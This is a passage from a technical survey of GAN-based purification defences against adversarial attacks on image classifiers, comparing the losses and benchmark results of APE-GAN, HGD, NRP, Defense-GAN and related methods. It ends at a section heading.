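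The attack never uses the correct label, so the purifier cannot learn to infer the label from the perturbation, which Patrick and colleagues suspected their FGSM-trained network had done. The perturbations are still strong. At a budget of 16/255, images that Naseer and colleagues computed on VGG-16 reduced the accuracy of a different classifier, Inception-ResNet v2, from 100% to 14.1%. They tried features from several VGG layers, and those from a middle layer produced the perturbations that transferred best. They suggest this is because earlier layers capture only low-level detail and later ones are too specific to the labels.

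Naseer and colleagues call this adversarial training in the input space. Their training procedure computes new attacks for every batch, but only on VGG. The attacks do not use the purifier's weights, so NRP is not trained on attacks against itself, unlike a classifier trained with Mądry and colleagues' method.

NRP learned from 25,000 photographs in MS-COCO, a dataset for object detection, cut into patches of 128 × 128 pixels. G minimises three losses together:

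- **Feature loss, weight 1:** the mean absolute difference between VGG's features for the output and for the clean original.
- **Pixel loss, weight 0.01:** the L2 distance between the output and the original.
- **Adversarial loss, weight 0.005:** the relativistic loss, −log σ(C(G(x′)) − C(x)).

The feature loss works like the one Liao and colleagues tried for HGD, except that the features come from VGG instead of the defended classifier. Naseer and colleagues included the pixel loss partly because it smooths the image, which can weaken a perturbation. The critic then has to train the network to restore the fine texture that smoothing removes. Unlike HGD, NRP has no direct connection from its input to its output, because Naseer and colleagues feared that such a connection would let adversarial noise back in.

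They retrained NRP with parts of the design changed, and compared the versions on clean images and on three attacks computed against other classifiers. Replacing the relativistic loss with an ordinary GAN loss made the defence less robust. Removing the pixel loss reduced performance slightly. Removing the feature loss did the most damage, because G failed to converge to a meaningful state. They also trained versions on random noise and on FGSM images in place of their own perturbations. The version trained on noise did not work against one family of transferred attacks, and the FGSM version did somewhat better.

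All of these versions keep a critic, so the comparison shows that the type of critic makes a difference, but not whether NRP needs one. The version without the feature loss still had a pixel loss and a critic, the same pair that APE-GAN relies on, and in NRP that pair was not enough. However, this is not a fair test of APE-GAN's training method, because Naseer and colleagues had chosen the small weights on the pixel and critic losses for use alongside a much larger feature loss.

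### A perfect 9 in place of a 4

A discriminator scores each of G's outputs by how common such an image is among clean images compared with G's outputs. The score doesn't depend on the attacked image G was given, so G's outputs as a group can be indistinguishable from clean images even if every one has the wrong content.

Suppose a dataset contains only 4s and 9s in equal numbers, and the generator G turns every attacked 4 into a flawless 9 and every attacked 9 into a flawless 4. The outputs have the same distribution as clean digits, so the optimal discriminator D* outputs 0.5 everywhere and the value function V is at its minimum, but the defended classifier gets every digit wrong. A G that ignored its input and returned a random clean digit would also minimize V.

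The relativistic loss subtracts the clean image's score from the output's score, but it still doesn't measure whether the two images show the same thing, because the critic scores each one separately.

The paired loss ties the output to the input. If the clean target is a 4, G incurs a large pixel or feature error whenever it outputs a 9. This matters most for ambiguous inputs. An attacker might add a faint line across the open top of a 4. G could score well with the critic by erasing the line or by darkening it into the closed loop of a 9, since both results look like clean digits. Only the paired loss, which compares the output with the original 4, penalises the 9.

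The adversarial loss also depends on the attacks in the training set. A photograph attacked at 8/255 looks clean to a person, so D has to learn to recognise patterns that people can't see. If every training attack is FGSM, D learns to distinguish what remains of an FGSM perturbation from clean detail, but the objective doesn't train it to recognise what remains of other attacks.

### The price of realism

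The two losses also conflict. Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2018) that when an image has lost information, no restoration method can minimise both its average error and the difference between the distributions of its outputs and of clean images. Past a certain point, making the outputs more realistic as a group must increase the average error. For mean squared error, they also proved that perfect realism requires at most twice the lowest achievable error.

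Suppose every pixel is like the ambiguous one from the discussion of pixel losses, where G receives 108 and the original was 100 three times out of four and 116 otherwise. G then has three obvious policies.

| G's output for a pixel of 108 | Mean squared error | Compared with clean pixels | Share of the damage to the toy classifier's score undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 104 | 48 | A value that never occurs | A quarter |
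| Always 100 | 64 | A real value, but too common | Half |
| 100 three times in four, otherwise 116, at random | 96 | Exactly the right mix | A quarter |

The squared loss favours 104, which a discriminator would detect at once. The random mix is undetectable, but its error is exactly twice as large, because G often picks the wrong one of the two values. (A purifier without a random input, such as APE-GAN's, would have to take the variation from the rest of the picture.)

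The last column uses the linear classifier from the earlier example. The realistic mix recovers no more of the score than the blurry average does, because both average 104 and, over thousands of pixels, a linear score depends only on the average. The policy that recovers the most of the score has neither the lowest squared error nor the most realistic output.

A deep classifier may benefit more from realism, because it was trained on sharp images and blurred ones are unlike them. Texture may also help it recognise the object. This is a reasonable argument for a discriminator, and it fits Naseer and colleagues' aim of recovering texture, but better classification would still be a side effect. A discriminator makes the output look more like a clean image, while the defender needs the output to keep its label, and the example shows that one can improve without the other.

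### Moving the critic to the attack

One remedy is to give the critic the label as well as the image. Matyasko and Chau do this in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018), whose defence has no purifier. Their critic scores adversarial images made to fool the classifier, and those scores are used to train the classifier.

Matyasko and Chau start from the idea that if an image confuses a classifier, it ought to confuse a person too. To make a robust classifier label a 4 as a 9, an attacker should have to change the image until it looks like a 9. They therefore call a classifier robust when the images that an attack makes it label "9" are indistinguishable from genuine 9s.

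The critic must compare pairs of images and labels, not images alone. An attack on a weak classifier barely changes the images, so as a population they look just like clean ones, and a critic that saw only images could not tell the two apart. But a barely altered 4 labeled "9" differs greatly from a genuine 9. The critic therefore has a separate output Dₖ for each class k, which learns to distinguish real images of class k from images of other classes that carry the label k after the attack.

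If Dₖ is high for genuine images, the classifier's objective is to minimise

L(x, y) − λ · log Dₖ(A(x, k))

Here L is the usual classification loss, A(x, k) is the image that results from attacking x until the classifier labels it k, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Training lowers the second term by changing the classifier's weights so that successful attacks have to look like real members of class k. This requires backpropagating through every step of the attack, which takes more computation but lets training account for how the attack will change when the weights change.

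An image that only just crosses the boundary between two classes tends to keep features of the original, so Matyasko and Chau continue the attack until the classifier is as confident in the wrong label as it usually is in the right label for a clean image. They then attack the altered image again, aiming for the original class, and add a loss that penalises the distance between the result and the original picture. This loss serves as a paired loss.

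They tested the method on MNIST with two networks. For each network, they measured the average L2 norm of the perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed, as a fraction of the image's norm. For the convolutional network, the average was 0.148 with ordinary training, 0.191 with adversarial training on FGSM images and 0.278 with the critic. Training with the critic also raised the network's error on clean digits from 0.64% to 0.93%.

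Matyasko and Chau then used their own attack to alter the 10,000 test digits and asked paid annotators to label the results. When the attack targeted the ordinary convolutional network, the annotators gave the attacker's label to 2.5% of the images. When it targeted the network trained with the critic, they did so for 92.3%, so most of the images that fooled that network also looked like another digit to people. A network trained to keep a wide margin between classes reached 81.8%, so much of this effect is possible without a critic.

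These attacks are a harder test than the oblivious attacks on APE-GAN. They used the classifier's own gradients, and the critic is not used after training, so there was no separate defence for the attacker to overlook. But the evidence covers only handwritten digits, and the adversarial training in the comparison used one-step attacks, not PGD. Matyasko and Chau also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 1,000 steps instead of its usual 10,000, and a longer search might have found smaller perturbations.

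## Can the network learn without matched pairs of attacked and clean images?

A defender who makes the attacked images already has the clean originals to pair them with, but someone who has only collected attacked images from elsewhere doesn't. With pairs, G also learns only from the attacks that the defender chose to make. Several designs therefore rely more on the discriminator, and some use no pairs. But a discriminator's score stays high when G turns an attacked 4 into a perfect 9, so each design needs another way to preserve the label.

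### Attack and restoration in a loop

*Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (Jiang, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) adapts CycleGAN, a method for translating images from one style to another without matched pairs. Its model, CycleAdvGAN, treats "clean" and "attacked" as the two styles. Generator A turns a clean image x into an attacked one, and generator G turns an attacked image x′ into a clean one. Each generator computes a perturbation and adds it to its input. One discriminator learns to tell G's outputs from real clean images, and another learns to tell A's outputs from images attacked with FGSM or its iterative version.

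Training combines three kinds of loss:

- **Adversarial losses:** each generator minimises (D(output) − 1)², where D is its discriminator. D in turn learns to return 1 for genuine images and 0 for generated ones. Jiang and colleagues chose this squared form because it makes training more stable than the logarithmic one.
- **Cycle loss:** E‖G(A(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖A(G(x′)) − x′‖₁, which is the pixel error after an image has passed through both generators.
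- **Classifier loss:** a penalty when the frozen classifier C labels A(x) correctly or labels G(x′) incorrectly.

The cycle loss needs no pairs because it compares each image with itself after a round trip. Jiang and colleagues added it because adversarial losses alone cannot guarantee that an input maps to the desired output, but the cycle loss can't guarantee this either. In a dataset of 4s and 9s, suppose G turns every attacked 4 into a clean 9 and every attacked 9 into a clean 4, and A exactly reverses each change. The cycle loss is then zero and the outputs have the right distribution, but every restored digit has the wrong label. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) describes a milder version of this problem in ordinary image translation. Adding a cycle loss to one translator helped it keep the layout of a scene, but it still confused style with content.

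The classifier loss rules out the swap because C would mislabel the restored 9. But the defender needs the true label of every attacked training image to compute this loss, so CycleAdvGAN requires labels instead of matched pairs.

Another weakness is that the second half of the cycle loss would reward incomplete cleaning if the attack were random. This half requires A to rebuild the attacked image x′ from the restored image G(x′). FGSM always turns a given clean image into the same attacked one, so rebuilding it is possible in principle. But PGD starts from a random point, so one clean image has many attacked versions, and A can rebuild the right one only if G leaves traces of the perturbation in its output. Jiang and colleagues trained only on FGSM and its iterated form, so their results don't show whether this happens.

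The attacks had L-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives accuracy before and after G processed the attacked images. In each case, G had trained on the same type of attack.

| Classifier | Clean images | FGSM | FGSM, restored | Iterated FGSM | Iterated FGSM, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 98.9% | 6.1% | 98.1% | 0.8% | 94.6% |
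| LeNet-5 with dropout (MNIST) | 99.1% | 10.5% | 92.5% | 1.1% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 85% | 10.3% | 54.8% | 9.0% | 44.8% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 84% | 13.2% | 43.8% | 9.0% | 38.6% |

G recovered most of the lost accuracy on MNIST but only about 40% to 60% of it on CIFAR-10. When Jiang and colleagues transferred FGSM images between the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, restoration raised accuracy only from 32.6% to 43.1%. They argue that attack and defence improve each other during training, but they report no accuracy for G on the images that A makes. They also don't retrain the system with individual losses removed, so the contribution of the cycle loss is unknown.

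The later *CAP-GAN* (Kang, Tran and colleagues, 2021) keeps the cycle and adds an identity loss, which penalises G for changing images that are already clean. It also adds feature-level losses, partly by training G to reproduce what the frozen classifier has learned. On CIFAR-10, the feature-level losses made the defence more robust than pixel-level losses alone, and the cycle improved it further. Kang and colleagues argue that the classifier's features can still differ when the pixels match well, as Liao and colleagues found with HGD.

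### Several generators and one critic

Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Adversarial defenses via a mixture of generators*, trained their generators without matched pairs or labels. They split the MNIST training set in half, kept one half clean as the discriminator's genuine examples, and attacked the other half. No attacked image therefore had its original among the clean ones.

Each generator first learned to copy its input over 10 passes through the data. In the main training, every generator processed every attacked image, and the discriminator scored all the results. Only the generator with the highest-scoring output was updated, while the discriminator learned from all the outputs. This was meant to make different generators specialise in different attacks without labels identifying the attack used on each image. At test time, the classifier received the highest-scoring output.

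This worked well for most attacks when one generator handled one type of attack. The classifier, which was 98.7% accurate on clean digits, reached 97.5% under FGSM, 93.5% under PGD and 98.9% under DeepFool, which looks for a small change that moves an image across the nearest class boundary. The FGSM budget was 0.5, enough to turn every pixel mid-grey. Accuracy was only 18.9% with heavy uniform noise and 11.4% with heavy Gaussian noise, which made the digits unrecognisable to people as well.

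Nothing in the discriminator's objective prevents a generator from swapping digits, so the high accuracies need another explanation. The training procedure probably provides it. A generator that starts by copying its input already draws the right digit, and cleaning up the strokes improves its score without the need to redraw the digit. The generators are also small. Each has five convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, so an output pixel depends on an 11 × 11 patch of the 28 × 28 image, and a generator would find it hard to coordinate changes across a whole digit. (Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk give a different reason for starting with copying: it stabilises training and helps to stop one generator from dominating.)

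The Gaussian noise result shows that the generator can change which digit an image depicts. Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk report that the classifier got every 1 right after this generator had processed the images. Ones make up 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, or 11.35%, which accounts for the entire 11.4% accuracy. Almost every other digit must therefore have received the wrong label. The simplest explanation is that the generator produced something like a 1 whatever its input. Training against a discriminator is meant to prevent this, because clean digits are not all 1s, but GAN training often gets stuck on a few kinds of output.

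Accuracy fell when they trained several generators jointly on several attacks, with as many generators as attacks:

| Attacks and generators | Trained jointly | Each generator trained separately on a known attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.4% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 64.2% | 73.9% |
| 9 | 63.3% | 73.9% |

Much of the drop from three attacks to five probably comes from the choice of attacks. The first three are FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, and the two added attacks include heavy uniform noise. The joint system's accuracy fell by 20 points, but the average of the single-attack accuracies, which involve no joint training, also fell by 15 points, from 96.6% for the first three attacks to 81.3% for all five.

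The 84.4% is also at the top of the range from repeated runs. Two more joint runs with three attacks gave 74.1% and 82.7%. Ten runs of a variant that starts from slightly altered copies of one generator ranged from 60.6% to 83.6%, with a mean of 74.2%. Results for five and nine attacks varied less.

Some generators specialised. In the nine-attack system, one produced the highest-scoring output only for images with the two heaviest kinds of noise. But specialisation did not raise accuracy, as a single large generator with somewhat more weights than the nine small ones together reached 66.7%. Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk prefer the mixture because its parts are easier to inspect and reuse.

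### Hiding the type of attack

A purifier can also fail on attacks that differ from those in its training set. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) used a discriminator to address this problem in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*. Their adversarial noise removing network (ARN) still needs matched pairs. Its encoder turns an attacked image into a list of features, and its decoder turns the features back into an image.

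The unusual part is an attack discriminator, which receives the features and predicts which of K training attacks produced the image. The encoder learns to make this prediction impossible. Its loss is lowest when the discriminator assigns every attack the same probability, 1/K:

−(1/K) · Σₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability the discriminator assigns to attack k. With two attacks, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 1.20, while 0.5 and 0.5 give the minimum, 0.69. Zhou and colleagues reason that features common to all attacks carry the picture's content, because attackers leave that content intact.

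But an encoder that returned the same features for every picture would also hide the type of attack perfectly. To prevent this, both the encoder and the decoder are trained with a squared pixel loss between the decoder's output and the clean original. Another loss pushes the features from each attack towards the same Gaussian distribution, in the hope that features from unfamiliar attacks will land there too. A further loss comes from an ordinary image discriminator and helps the decoder avoid blur.

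In their main comparison, they trained ARN, APE-GAN and HGD on the same two versions of PGD, one aimed at a chosen wrong label and one at any wrong label. The table gives error rates on four attacks computed against the classifier alone and not used in training. JSMA makes large changes to selected pixels, the spatial attack shifts parts of the picture slightly, and the Wasserstein attack moves brightness between nearby pixels.

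| Unseen attack | MNIST: APE-GAN | MNIST: HGD | MNIST: ARN | CIFAR-10: APE-GAN | CIFAR-10: HGD | CIFAR-10: ARN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 23.2% | 13.3% | 11.5% |
| JSMA | 36.5% | 50.6% | 16.8% | 39.1% | 38.7% | 35.5% |
| Spatial | 16.6% | 21.3% | 9.1% | 47.2% | 42.9% | 36.8% |
| Wasserstein | 34.0% | 50.4% | 25.8% | 42.8% | 37.7% | 24.2% |

ARN had the lowest error in every case, and its advantage on MNIST was largest where the attack least resembled PGD. However, an attack's strength seems to matter as much as whether ARN had trained on it. On CIFAR-10, ARN's error was 38.7% under untargeted PGD, which was part of its training, but only 11.5% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was new to it.

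Training on more varied attacks helped further. When Zhou and colleagues replaced one of the PGD versions with the spatial attack on MNIST, error under the Wasserstein attack fell from 25.8% to 16.3%, though error under untargeted PGD rose from 1.9% to 3.7%.

They also removed ARN's losses one at a time on CIFAR-10. Without the attack discriminator, which compares attacks with each other, ARN lost its advantage on unseen attacks. Without the Gaussian loss, it did much worse on the spatial attack. Removing the image discriminator, which compares images with clean ones, lowered accuracy only slightly.

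### Searching among clean images

A defender can avoid training on attacked images. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained an ordinary GAN with a Wasserstein critic on clean images alone. Its generator, written g here to distinguish it from the inverse network G, turns a short list of random numbers z, called a latent code, into an image.

To purify an image x′, Defense-GAN looks for the code whose picture is nearest to it:

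minimise ‖g(z) − x′‖² over z

The classifier then receives g(z) instead of x′. Since g can generate only images like those in its training set, it should be unable to reproduce the perturbation. Defense-GAN doesn't assume a particular attack, but it does assume that g can closely reproduce every clean image and cannot reproduce the perturbation.

The search uses gradient descent. It starts from a random code, computes how the distance changes as each number in z changes, and takes a small step in the direction that reduces it:

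zᵗ⁺¹ = zᵗ − η · ∇_z ‖g(zᵗ) − x′‖²

Here η is the step size. The distance has many local minima, so one search can end at a poor match. Samangouei and colleagues therefore run L steps from each of R random starting codes and keep the best result.

With L = 200 and R = 10, purifying one image takes 2,000 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through g, while an inverse network needs only one forward pass. Even with the ten searches running in parallel, each 28 × 28 image took about 0.68 seconds on an Nvidia GeForce GTX Titan X graphics card. At that speed, purifying the 10,000 MNIST test images would take nearly two hours.

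The number of steps also affects accuracy. Samangouei and colleagues measured this on MNIST with ten starting codes, using FGSM images computed on a substitute classifier at a perturbation budget of 0.3.

| Search steps L | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

A longer search keeps improving the copies of clean digits, but after a certain point g also begins to reproduce some of the perturbation, so the defence depends partly on stopping early. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to choose without knowing the attack.

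The number of starting codes matters even more. With 100 steps, accuracy on attacked digits was 53.3% with one starting code and 94.6% with twenty. Accuracy on clean digits was also lower with a single starting code, at 70.4%. A search that gets stuck still returns a picture typical of g's output, but it may show the wrong digit.

Samangouei and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reduced one undefended MNIST classifier to 14.1% accuracy, but that with Defense-GAN its accuracy was 98.9%. Their results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, give reason for caution. With the same classifier and an FGSM budget of 0.3, accuracy was 87.9% under the white-box attack, but only 58.6% and 47.9% when they computed the attack on two substitute classifiers. An attacker who knows everything could use the substitutes too, so accuracy under the best available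 attack must be lower than 87.9%. Samangouei and colleagues argue that the search protects the system because an attacker would have to carry gradients back through all L steps, but later attackers found ways to avoid doing so.

### Training a network to find the code

Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019), in *Invert and Defend*, shortened the search by training an encoder I to predict a good starting code. Their method, InvGAN, uses no real images at this stage. The defender draws a random code z, generates the picture g(z), and trains I to recover z from it. The codes and pictures are matched pairs of a kind, but g can generate an unlimited number of them without any attacked images.

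The encoder is trained with three losses. The first measures the distance between z and the recovered code I(g(z)). The second measures the difference between the image g(z) and the image g generates from the recovered code. It stops decreasing once the two images are within a set distance of each other, because forcing an exact pixel match tends to produce blur. The third comes from a discriminator that learns to distinguish g's original images from the reconstructed ones.

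To purify an attacked image x′, InvGAN runs gradient descent as before, but from only one starting code, I(x′). Lin and colleagues still used 1,000 steps in their defence experiments. They also prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, an encoder that recovers the codes in its training set will approximately recover new random codes with high probability. This guarantee applies only to images generated by g, not to real photographs or attacked images.

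The difference matters on CIFAR-10, where g cannot draw close copies of many photographs. Lin and colleagues reconstructed clean test images with a simple GAN and passed the results to a classifier:

| Method | Mean squared pixel error | Accuracy on reconstructed clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search from random codes | 0.03 | 44% |
| InvGAN's encoder alone | 0.10 | 59% |
| InvGAN's encoder and 200 search steps | 0.08 | 59% |

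The direct search reproduced the original pixels most closely but lost the correct label most often. The encoder's outputs also scored better on two standard measures of image realism, but 41% of them were misclassified even without an attack. With a larger GAN, InvGAN reached 66% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95% for the undefended classifier.

Lin and colleagues also trained an encoder without a discriminator. Accuracy on reconstructed images was 60.3%, compared with 62.5% for the full version. The simpler encoder also lacked the loss on codes and the tolerance in the picture loss, so it is unclear how much of the 2.2-point difference came from the discriminator.

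Under attacks computed on the bare classifier, InvGAN was usually better than Lin and colleagues' own run of Defense-GAN, though not always:

| Dataset | Defense-GAN, FGSM | InvGAN, FGSM | Defense-GAN, Carlini and Wagner | InvGAN, Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83% | 78% | 96% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 34% | 28% | 80% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43% | 60% | 44% | 58% |
| CelebA (faces) | 88% | 90% | 88% | 92% |

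On CIFAR-10, InvGAN's accuracy under attack was only 6 to 8 points below its 66% on clean images, so most of the accuracy loss comes from reconstruction rather than the attack. A generator that can reproduce more of the clean images should reduce this loss. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) keeps the search for a latent code but replaces the GAN with a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that can generate images in very few steps. The search matches high-level perceptual features as well as pixels.

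## How much accuracy is recovered when the attacker ignores the defence?

The best results for APE-GAN and HGD come from tests in which the researchers attack the classifier alone, pass the altered images through the purifier, and count how many the classifier then gets right. Both papers call these attacks "white-box", although the attacker is oblivious to the purifier.

Shen and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with complete access to the "target model", including its architecture and all its parameters. The target model is only the classifier, so an attacker could know every weight in it without knowing that a purifier exists. Liao and colleagues use the term in the same way, although they concede in a footnote that such an attacker is "oblivious" under Carlini and Wagner's definition.

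The test still covers a realistic case. A company might put a private purifier in front of a classifier that anyone can download, and an attacker would then have access to the classifier but not the purifier.

### APE-GAN's results

The table gives the share of attacked images that each classifier got wrong, with and without APE-GAN in front of it. Like JSMA, the L0 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack changes as few pixels as it can, but may change those a lot.

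| Attack | MNIST, bare | CIFAR-10, bare | ImageNet, bare | MNIST, APE-GAN | CIFAR-10, APE-GAN | ImageNet, APE-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.3% | 77.8% | 72.9% | 2.8% | 26.4% | 40.1% |
| DeepFool | 97.1% | 98.3% | 98.4% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 45.9% |
| JSMA | 97.8% | 94.1% | 98.7% | 38.6% | 38.3% | 45.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27.0% | 46.9% | 29.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 1.5% | 30.5% | 26.1% |
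| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.2% | 32.2% | 27.0% |

APE-GAN was trained on FGSM attacks, and against them it recovered about 98% of the lost accuracy on MNIST, 76% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on ImageNet. It raised the error on clean CIFAR-10 images only from 9.9% to 10.3%, and lowered the error on images with mild random noise from 11.3% to 10.7%.

After subtracting each classifier's error on clean images, APE-GAN leaves less error under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack than under FGSM on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Total error on CIFAR-10 is higher for the L2 attack because Shen and colleagues ran the two attacks on different classifiers. The one they used for the L2 attack gets 20.2% of clean images wrong and 30.5% wrong after the attack and APE-GAN, a difference of about 10 points. For FGSM the difference is 16.5 points. On ImageNet they used Inception v3 for both attacks.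 Its error on clean photographs is 22.9%, and its error after APE-GAN was within about 3 points of that under the L2 attack and 17 points above it under FGSM.

The likely reason is that Shen and colleagues set the attack's confidence margin κ to 0. The attack then aims for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and a small disturbance can reverse it. They had to store their attacked images as floating-point numbers, because rounding the pixels to the usual 256 levels seriously degraded them. DeepFool doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also aims for a small change yet left 45.9% error on ImageNet. That test used a different classifier, ResNet50, so the results don't separate the effects of the attack and the classifier.

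APE-GAN did much worse on MNIST when the attacker changed a few pixels by a large amount. The error rate was still 38.6% under JSMA and 27.0% under the L0 attack, compared with less than 3% for every other attack in the table. APE-GAN was trained on FGSM images, in which nearly every pixel changes by the same amount, so its training data had no examples of isolated bright pixels, which can look like ink on a handwritten digit.

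APE-GAN was also less effective on MNIST when the attack's budget exceeded the training budget. Trained at 0.3, it left 2.8% error at 0.3 but 21.0% at 0.4. On ImageNet, where the training budget was 8/255, the attack's budget made little difference, and error rose only from 38.0% at 4/255 to 42.4% at 16/255. The undefended classifier's error barely changed over that range either, because a larger step does little to strengthen single-step FGSM.

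### Combining APE-GAN with adversarial training

A defender can also put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Shen and colleagues tried this against FGSM on CIFAR-10, using the purifier they had trained at a budget of 0.1.

| FGSM budget | No defence | APE-GAN | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.8% | 26.4% | 12.2% | 23.7% |
| 0.2 | 84.7% | 45.2% | 39.6% | 36.4% |
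| 0.3 | 86.3% | 55.9% | 73.7% | 53.7% |
| 0.4 | 87.2% | 63.4% | 81.7% | 63.2% |

At the budget APE-GAN was trained for, adversarial training alone was the best defence, and adding APE-GAN nearly doubled the error. The classifier had learned to handle FGSM images, and APE-GAN turned them into images of a different kind. At budgets of 0.2 and above, the combination had the lowest error, though at 0.4 it was only slightly better than APE-GAN alone.

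The combination helped far more against FGSM in two steps of 0.1. Error on CIFAR-10 was 72.6% with adversarial training alone and 26.5% with both defences, and on MNIST it fell from 32.0% to 1.9%. A classifier that resists one-step attacks but fails at two steps has probably learned patterns specific to one-step attacks, so this form of adversarial training is a weak baseline. Shen and colleagues also appear to have computed these images on the original classifier, before adversarial training. If so, neither defence was tested against an attack designed for it.

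### HGD and the 2017 competition

Liao and colleagues compared HGD with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier partly on attacks computed against other networks. At a budget of 16/255, ensemble adversarial training gave 58.0% accuracy on oblivious attacks and 62.0% on images transferred from Inception v4. HGD with the logit loss scored about 11 points higher on the first and 10 points higher on the second. HGD had an advantage because its training set contained the same two families of attack as the test sets.

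The denoiser also worked with a classifier and classes it had not seen in training. Liao and colleagues put the denoiser trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, and accuracy at budget 16 rose from 38.4% to 71.7%, compared with 72.9% for a denoiser trained for that ResNet. They trained another denoiser on 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250, where it raised accuracy at the same budget from 15.3% to 65.7%. HGD must have learned something about the perturbations that does not depend on recognising particular objects.

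In Google Brain's NIPS 2017 competition, HGD came first among 107 teams. The organisers tested each team's entry in the defence track on 5,000 photographs that the teams had not seen, using all the submitted attacks, 91 that aimed for any wrong label and 65 that aimed for a chosen one. HGD's normalised score, calculated from accuracy across all the attacks, was 0.9532. The next four teams scored between 0.9106 and 0.9235.

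The contest was a broader test than researchers usually set themselves, because other people designed the attacks. But attacks and defences were separate entries, and Liao and colleagues describe no stage at which attackers could compute gradients through a finished defence. Attackers could guess that some opponents would use denoisers, but the contest as described did not test HGD against anyone who had its weights.

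The winning entry averaged the raw scores of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser trained with the feature loss on 14 kinds of attack. Two of the classifiers had already undergone ensemble adversarial training. The entry's score therefore reflects the whole combination, and how much the denoisers contributed is unknown.

### Better transferred attacks

Two years later, three members of HGD's team helped show how much HGD's success had depended on the attacks it faced. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) observed that defended classifiers tend to rely on different regions of an image than ordinary classifiers do. An attack computed on an ordinary classifier closely fits the regions that classifier relies on, so it often fails on a defended one.

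Their remedy is to look for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. With shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction there are 441 copies, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. But a small shift hardly changes how a convolutional network responds, so Dong and colleagues compute one gradient and blur it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL(x, y))

W is a small grid of weights, largest in the middle, and ∗ replaces each gradient value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The same change can be used in iterated attacks. Their best version fooled eight defences, including HGD, 82% of the time on average. They designed it with such defences in mind, so they were not strictly oblivious, but the attack relies entirely on transfer and takes no gradient from the defence.

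Naseer and colleagues used these attacks to compare NRP with earlier purifiers. They computed the adversarial images on a group of four ordinary classifiers, with a budget of 16/255, and placed each purifier in front of an Inception-ResNet v2 that already had ensemble adversarial training. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. "Momentum" means that each step of an iterated attack keeps part of the previous steps' direction, and "random resizing" means that the attacker varies the image's size and padding while computing the gradient.

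| Transferred attack | APE-GAN | HGD | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.0% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| FGSM, blurred gradient | 42.1% | 29.9% | 7.9% |
| Momentum | 44.6% | 38.6% | 10.1% |
| Momentum, blurred gradient | 69.3% | 73.3% | 27.8% |
| Random resizing | 59.6% | 57.7% | 11.4% |
| Random resizing, blurred gradient | 74.5% | 82.6% | 31.9% |

HGD blocked 95% of the attacks in the first row and 17% in the last, although the budget was the same and the attacker used none of HGD's parameters. NRP did much better than both older purifiers, but its failure rate also rose more than eightfold from the weakest attack to the strongest. Robust accuracy measured under oblivious attacks can therefore become outdated when someone finds a way to make the attacks transfer better.

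NRP did best against perturbations from generator networks that Naseer and several of the same colleagues had developed earlier to fool ordinary classifiers. At budget 16, the strongest of these cut the undefended classifier's accuracy from 97.8% to 23.7%, and NRP restored it to 94.1%. One such attack also cut the detection score of Mask-RCNN, a network that finds and outlines objects, from 59.9 to 8.1, and NRP raised it to 50.3.

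### Can a purifier improve clean images?

NRP lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 97.8% to 95.6%, and Mask-RCNN's detection score without an attack from 59.9 to 54.4. In *EITGAN*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to eliminate such losses. Their generator combines a super-resolution network, which restores image detail, with a second network that adds a "positive perturbation" meant to push the classifier towards the correct label. They report that the classifier did better on the resulting images than on the clean originals, and that people could still recognise the pictures.

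This is plausible, since HGD also seemed to add a helpful perturbation. But a purifier that makes a classifier more accurate than it was on clean images is doing part of the classification itself. The attacks may also have given away the correct labels, as Patrick and colleagues suspected in their own FGSM test, so the comparison between restored attacked images and clean ones needs care. Zhao and colleagues' result is evidence that purifying need not reduce accuracy on clean images, but it doesn't show how well EITGAN works against an attacker who knows it is there.

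### MagNet and sparse changes

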